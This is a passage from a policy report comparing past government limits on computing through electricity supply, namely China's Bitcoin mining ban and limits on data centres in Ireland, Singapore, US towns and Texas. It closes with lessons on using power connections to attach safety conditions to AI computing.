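- falling prices for uninstalled chips while the rent for powered buildings rises

Higher electricity prices alone would show only that suppliers were earning more. Chip rental prices are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI reported in May that they had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026, but the rent covers both the chip and the power to run it, so a shortage of either could have caused the rise. The resale price of chips not yet installed would distinguish between these causes.

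## What happened when governments used electricity to limit computing

Governments have limited computing several times since 2019 to protect their power supply. China cut off its cryptocurrency miners, Ireland stopped connecting most new data centres around Dublin, and Texas passed a law that lets utilities disconnect large users in an emergency. Singapore and dozens of American towns used land and building permits instead, though electricity was one of their main reasons.

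### China cuts off its miners

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. The combined speed of all the machines is called the hashrate and is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle. Miners go where electricity is cheap, which for years meant China. In September 2019 China had 75.5 per cent of the world's hashrate. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that this share had already fallen to 46 per cent by April 2021, before the crackdown.

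On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet that deals with financial risk called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. The provinces enforced it by cutting off electricity. On 18 June, for example, agencies in Sichuan told electricity companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mines by 20 June. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the global hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June. It reached its lowest point on 27 June, 37 days after the committee's announcement.

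Formal national rules came only in September, when the planning commission (NDRC) and ten other agencies published a notice. By then the stated aim had shifted towards saving energy and cutting carbon emissions, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The notice banned power generators from supplying miners. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) adds that the agencies singled out small hydropower companies, barred miners from the electricity market, planned higher electricity prices for them and told banks to stop serving them.

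George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, measured how China's ban on Bitcoin mining affected electricity use. They compared the four western provinces that had hosted nearly 90 per cent of Chinese mining with the rest of the country, before and after the ban. The ban cut consumption in the four provinces by 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59 per cent of China's total. That is a continuous load of about 6.4 GW (4,679 GWh ÷ 730 hours), compared with the roughly 4 GW needed by all the AI chips now in China.

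### Where the miners went

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of the hashrate from the locations that mining pools report. A pool is a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The last column of the table instead uses data from the mining company Luxor, published in Philpot (2026), *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*.

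| Share of global hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | About 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

The fall in Bitcoin's worldwide computing power lasted about six months. The network pays out a fixed number of coins however many machines take part, so every Chinese machine that stopped raised the earnings of machines elsewhere. By late December, computing power had almost fully recovered, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

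George and colleagues traced part of this movement through trade records. Chinese exports of mining machines to the United States rose, and the machines went mainly to states that already had mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Businesses in the mining states used more electricity, most of it from old coal plants. This leakage offset 31 to 37 per cent of the reduction in China, or a little over 2 GW.

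The true leakage was probably larger, because the estimate covers only China and the United States, and Kazakhstan and Russia also gained miners. Kazakhstan's coal emits about 50 per cent more carbon than China's for the same electricity. Fortune (2022) reports that Bitcoin mining emitted 17 per cent more carbon per kilowatt-hour in August 2021 than in 2020. Total emissions could still have fallen, because George and colleagues found that fossil generation in China and the United States combined dropped by 0.5 per cent.

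### The miners who stayed

China's reported share rose from zero in August 2021 to 22 per cent in September. Nobody could build that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had never stopped and had used foreign internet connections to hide their location during the worst of the crackdown. The zero in the table is therefore too low.

Mining in China has since grown again in absolute terms. Luxor estimates it at about 115 EH/s in mid-2026, nearly as much as the whole world had in August 2021. But newer machines use far less power for the same work. At an assumed 25 joules per trillion guesses, 115 EH/s would draw about 2.9 GW, less than half the power demand the ban removed.

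Bitcoin mining has rebounded in China since the 2021 ban for mostly local reasons. One miner in Xinjiang told Reuters (*Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*) that much of the region's energy cannot be sent elsewhere, "so you consume it in the form of crypto mining". A source at a mining-machine maker blamed local governments that had built too many data centres and were short of cash. Beijing expelled a former official in Jiangxi province partly for helping miners, BNN Bloomberg reported. But it has not removed the incentive to help them. In February 2026 Chinese regulators repeated the ban and ordered existing mines to close, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

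### Telling mining from other computing

China's rule depended on what the machines computed. The NDRC told local officials to distinguish cryptocurrency mining from cloud computing and big data, which the government wanted to promote, and its notice banned mines disguised as data centres.

Mining is unusually easy to recognise because most Bitcoin machines can do nothing else and must keep contacting a mining pool. In Jiangsu province, the telecoms regulator found hidden miners by tracing about 4,500 internet addresses. The miners used about 0.01 per cent of the province's electricity, according to Fortune (2021), or roughly 10 megawatts spread over many sites. The NDRC also told officials to look for abnormal power use, but a grid company would hardly notice such a small load.

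In 2022 Shanghai's economic and planning commissions ordered data centre operators to check for cryptocurrency mining by their customers as well as in their own operations, and to sign a pledge by 25 June. An operator that broke the pledge could face higher electricity prices and a penalty under the public credit system. Of these cases, this one comes closest to supplying power on condition that the customer avoids a certain kind of computing.

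A ban on one use of computing hardware also leaves it free for other uses. The developers of the cryptocurrency Ethereum chose to end mining in September 2022. George and colleagues found that miners then moved some of their graphics chips, which can do many kinds of work, to other currencies, and that this undid about 30 per cent of the electricity saving. AI chips are just as versatile, so a rule against one type of AI work would probably lose some of its electricity saving in the same way.

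### Dublin's closed queue

Data centres used 5 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 14 per cent in 2021. Most of them were around Dublin. The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, worried that the grid could not keep up and the country might face blackouts. In June 2021 it consulted on several options, including a formal moratorium.

Ireland's regulator rejected a moratorium on new data centre connections. In November 2021 it told the grid companies to judge each application by whether the site was in a congested area, whether it would provide its own generation and whether it could cut its demand when asked. EirGrid, which runs the transmission network, then said it did not expect to connect new data centres in the Dublin area before 2028, so the result was still close to a moratorium.

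The restriction controlled who could join the queue for a connection, but it had little effect on total computing for years because existing contracts stayed valid. Data centres kept using more of the capacity they had already contracted, and their consumption rose from about 4 TWh in 2021 to about 7 TWh in 2024, or 22 per cent of national demand. Contracts already signed could raise that share to 31 per cent by 2034, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026).

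Some developers planned to generate their own power with gas from the gas network. In 2022 the government declared that data centres running mainly on their own fossil-fuel plants would conflict with national policy. Other developers presumably built abroad, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

In December 2025 Ireland's regulator replaced its case-by-case approach with standard conditions. A new data centre above the size threshold must match its demand with generation or storage. After a six-year transition, it must also meet at least 80 per cent of its yearly use with new renewable power generated in Ireland. The conditions concern reliability and emissions, and apply equally to a bank's servers and an AI company's.

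### Singapore's pause

Singapore has little land and imports almost all its fuel. By 2020 its data centres used about 7 per cent of its electricity. In 2019 the government stopped releasing state land for new data centres and approving them on industrial land, which in a city-state amounts to a national ban. It did this quietly, and many in the industry found that their applications made no progress.

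Singapore's pause ended in January 2022, and the government then made companies compete for new capacity. It planned to award 60 megawatts in the first round but awarded about 80 in July 2023, to Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. Applicants' data centres could use no more than 1.3 times as much power in total as their IT equipment used. Officials also gave some weight to the computing itself, but only for what it would add to Singapore's economy. In 2024 the government promised at least 300 megawatts more.

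Meanwhile, developers moved to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. Johor had roughly 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 it had several hundred, with more than a gigawatt under construction or planned. That planned and unfinished capacity was more than ten times what Singapore awarded in its first round. Cheap land and power would have drawn some developers anyway, so the pause does not explain all of the growth.

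### Votes against data centres

Public opposition has grown fastest in the United States. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, approving 27 measures against data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped them. Measures usually reach the ballot where opposition is already organised, so the result overstates opposition nationwide, though it was lopsided in almost every place that voted.

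More than 25 New Jersey municipalities had banned data centres by August (Hayes, 2026, *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*). Residents complain mostly about energy and water use, noise and pollution. In Andover Township, officials first moved to rezone an industrial site for a data centre, then banned data centres after residents shouted them down at a meeting. "All the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness," said the mayor, Tom Walsh.

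The worry about household bills has some basis. A study for Virginia's legislature, described by Marciniak, found that data centres there were paying the full cost of serving them, but estimated that the power plants and lines needed for future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill. In west London, the grid became so congested, partly because of data centres, that some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

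Protest can also change a project without stopping it. In Chile, a court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in 2024 because the environmental assessment did not cover how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling.

### Moratoria in court

American towns control land use, so they can refuse a building even when the grid has room for it. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters approved a charter ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis, which was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, sued on 12 November. It says it has permits and has spent more than $42 million, and that Ohio law protects projects that are this far along.

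Similar arguments have had mixed results:

- In Chatham County, North Carolina, a state judge exempted a developer from a one-year moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The developer had spent $11 million on a 750-megawatt project.
- In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge, partly because its claims about its property rights were inconsistent. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* notes that the developer can sue again.
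- In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre in November under the old zoning rules because the developer had applied before the city tightened them.

Other developers claim in lawsuits that local officials exceeded their authority or denied them due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. These cases are at an early stage. So far, projects that already have permits or have spent large sums seem the hardest to stop, so moratoria are mainly useful against future sites.

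The Chatham County project would have served cryptocurrency miners, but the moratorium still covered it. Local bans generally define a data centre by its building or power demand, whatever computing it does. New York State did distinguish by type of computing in 2022. To cut emissions, it imposed a two-year halt on new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply cryptocurrency mines on the same site. Miners could still buy electricity from the grid.

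Statewide limits on data centres have been harder to enact. In 2026 Maine's legislature approved a pause on those above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

Nobody has measured leakage between American towns. Developers should be able to move easily, since a town's ban stops at its boundary and many of them already pursue the same project in several places. Each new ban leaves them fewer places to go, but a few thousand acres in a willing county can hold several gigawatts of data centres.

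### Texas and the emergency switch

In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to more than 4 million Texas homes and businesses, and over 200 people died. Four years later the state expected very large new demand from data centres, and legislators wanted to protect households better next time.

The Texas law, in force since June 2025, covers customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts. ERCOT can also tell some large customers to switch to their backup generators before blackouts become necessary. Hospitals and other critical users are exempt. The law is meant to keep the grid reliable, and it applies the same rules to steel mills and AI campuses.

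The legislators also wanted to clear out speculative requests, so developers must say whether they are seeking power for the same project elsewhere in Texas. The rule did not shrink the queue soon enough, and in August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data centre connections while the state audited a queue of 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand as of late 2025.

The utility commission adopted its connection rules on 18 September. It dropped a non-refundable fee proposed in March and gave developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The commission made these concessions to the industry even though the governor had just halted connections, perhaps because Texas wants the investment.

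Texas politics could change the rules again. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, called for a moratorium on data centers in July (van Waasbergen, 2026, *Texas lieutenant governor candidate calls for moratorium on data centers*). In November a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, won the governorship, and *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (DIGITIMES, 2026) treats her victory as a new source of uncertainty for developers. Rural counties that want to slow construction face legal threats (Arauz Peña, 2026, *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*). Texas counties have very little power over land use.

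The law has probably limited computing very little. The compulsory cut does not apply to data centres connected before 2026, and a site with its own generators can keep computing after the utility disconnects it.

### How quickly the limits worked and how long they lasted

| Limit | What it depended on | Time to take effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's mining ban | What the machines compute | 37 days to the lowest hashrate | Still law, widely evaded |
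| Dublin connections | Congestion, own generation, flexibility | Five months from consultation to order | Replaced by standard conditions |
| Singapore's pause | Being a data centre | At once, for new sites | Ended in 2022; capacity awarded by competition |
| American local bans | Land use, sometimes megawatts | Weeks to months | Spreading, with several in court |
| Texas emergency cuts | Size and connection date | 15 months from law to connection rules | In force |

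China acted fastest against computing that was already running. The miners had no court that could delay the cut, and officials switched off whole sites without waiting for written national rules. The democracies could also move in weeks when they only had to stop new projects, as Abbott did. But they almost never switched off an existing data centre, because contracts, permits and courts protect its owner.

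China imposed its limit quickly, but the limit did not last. Five years after Beijing banned cryptocurrency mining, mining in China still draws perhaps 3 GW, because surplus power is worthless to a province that cannot export it. Ireland and Singapore kept their blanket restrictions for only three or four years, but the rules that replaced them have wider support because they allow some data centres. Singapore is hard to place in this comparison because it holds elections, but one party has governed since 1959, and the government could impose the pause with little debate.

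### What this means for AI

None of these limits depended on AI safety. The limits on data centres addressed reliability, bills, emissions or the local environment, and only the rules on cryptocurrency mining depended on what was computed. The cases therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a safety condition would work, but they are relevant to each of the five uses of a power connection that supporters have proposed.

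Even in China, authorities had trouble using electricity consumption to find small computing sites. Large sites are easier to find, and Texas now gets better information simply by requiring developers to disclose duplicate requests for electricity.

Governments slowed growth within their territories after a delay, which can last years if earlier contracts stand, as in Dublin. Leakage would probably be slower for AI than for mining, because miners can ship machines abroad in weeks, while an AI campus takes about two years to build and advanced chips need American licences for many destinations. But AI companies can send work to existing data centres in other countries almost instantly, as George and colleagues point out, so their estimate of one-third is a poor guide to how much a limit on AI would lose to leakage.

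Singapore's competition is the best evidence for offering access in exchange for commitments. Companies accepted strict efficiency rules for a share of 80 megawatts, and officials chose among the companies partly on their wider value to the country. A government could add safety commitments to the same kind of contest, as long as capacity stayed scarce.

Conditions on electricity supply need a penalty large enough to change behaviour. Shanghai threatened higher electricity prices, which would ruin most cryptocurrency miners. At mid-2026 prices, a mining machine using 25 joules per trillion guesses earns about $50 for each megawatt-hour it consumes. An AI data centre earns about $2,700 per megawatt-hour, by the estimates of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so it could easily pay ten times the normal electricity price. The effective threat to an AI company would be losing power altogether.

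Only China has cut off computing on a large scale, and its miners, unlike most AI campuses, seldom had backup generators.
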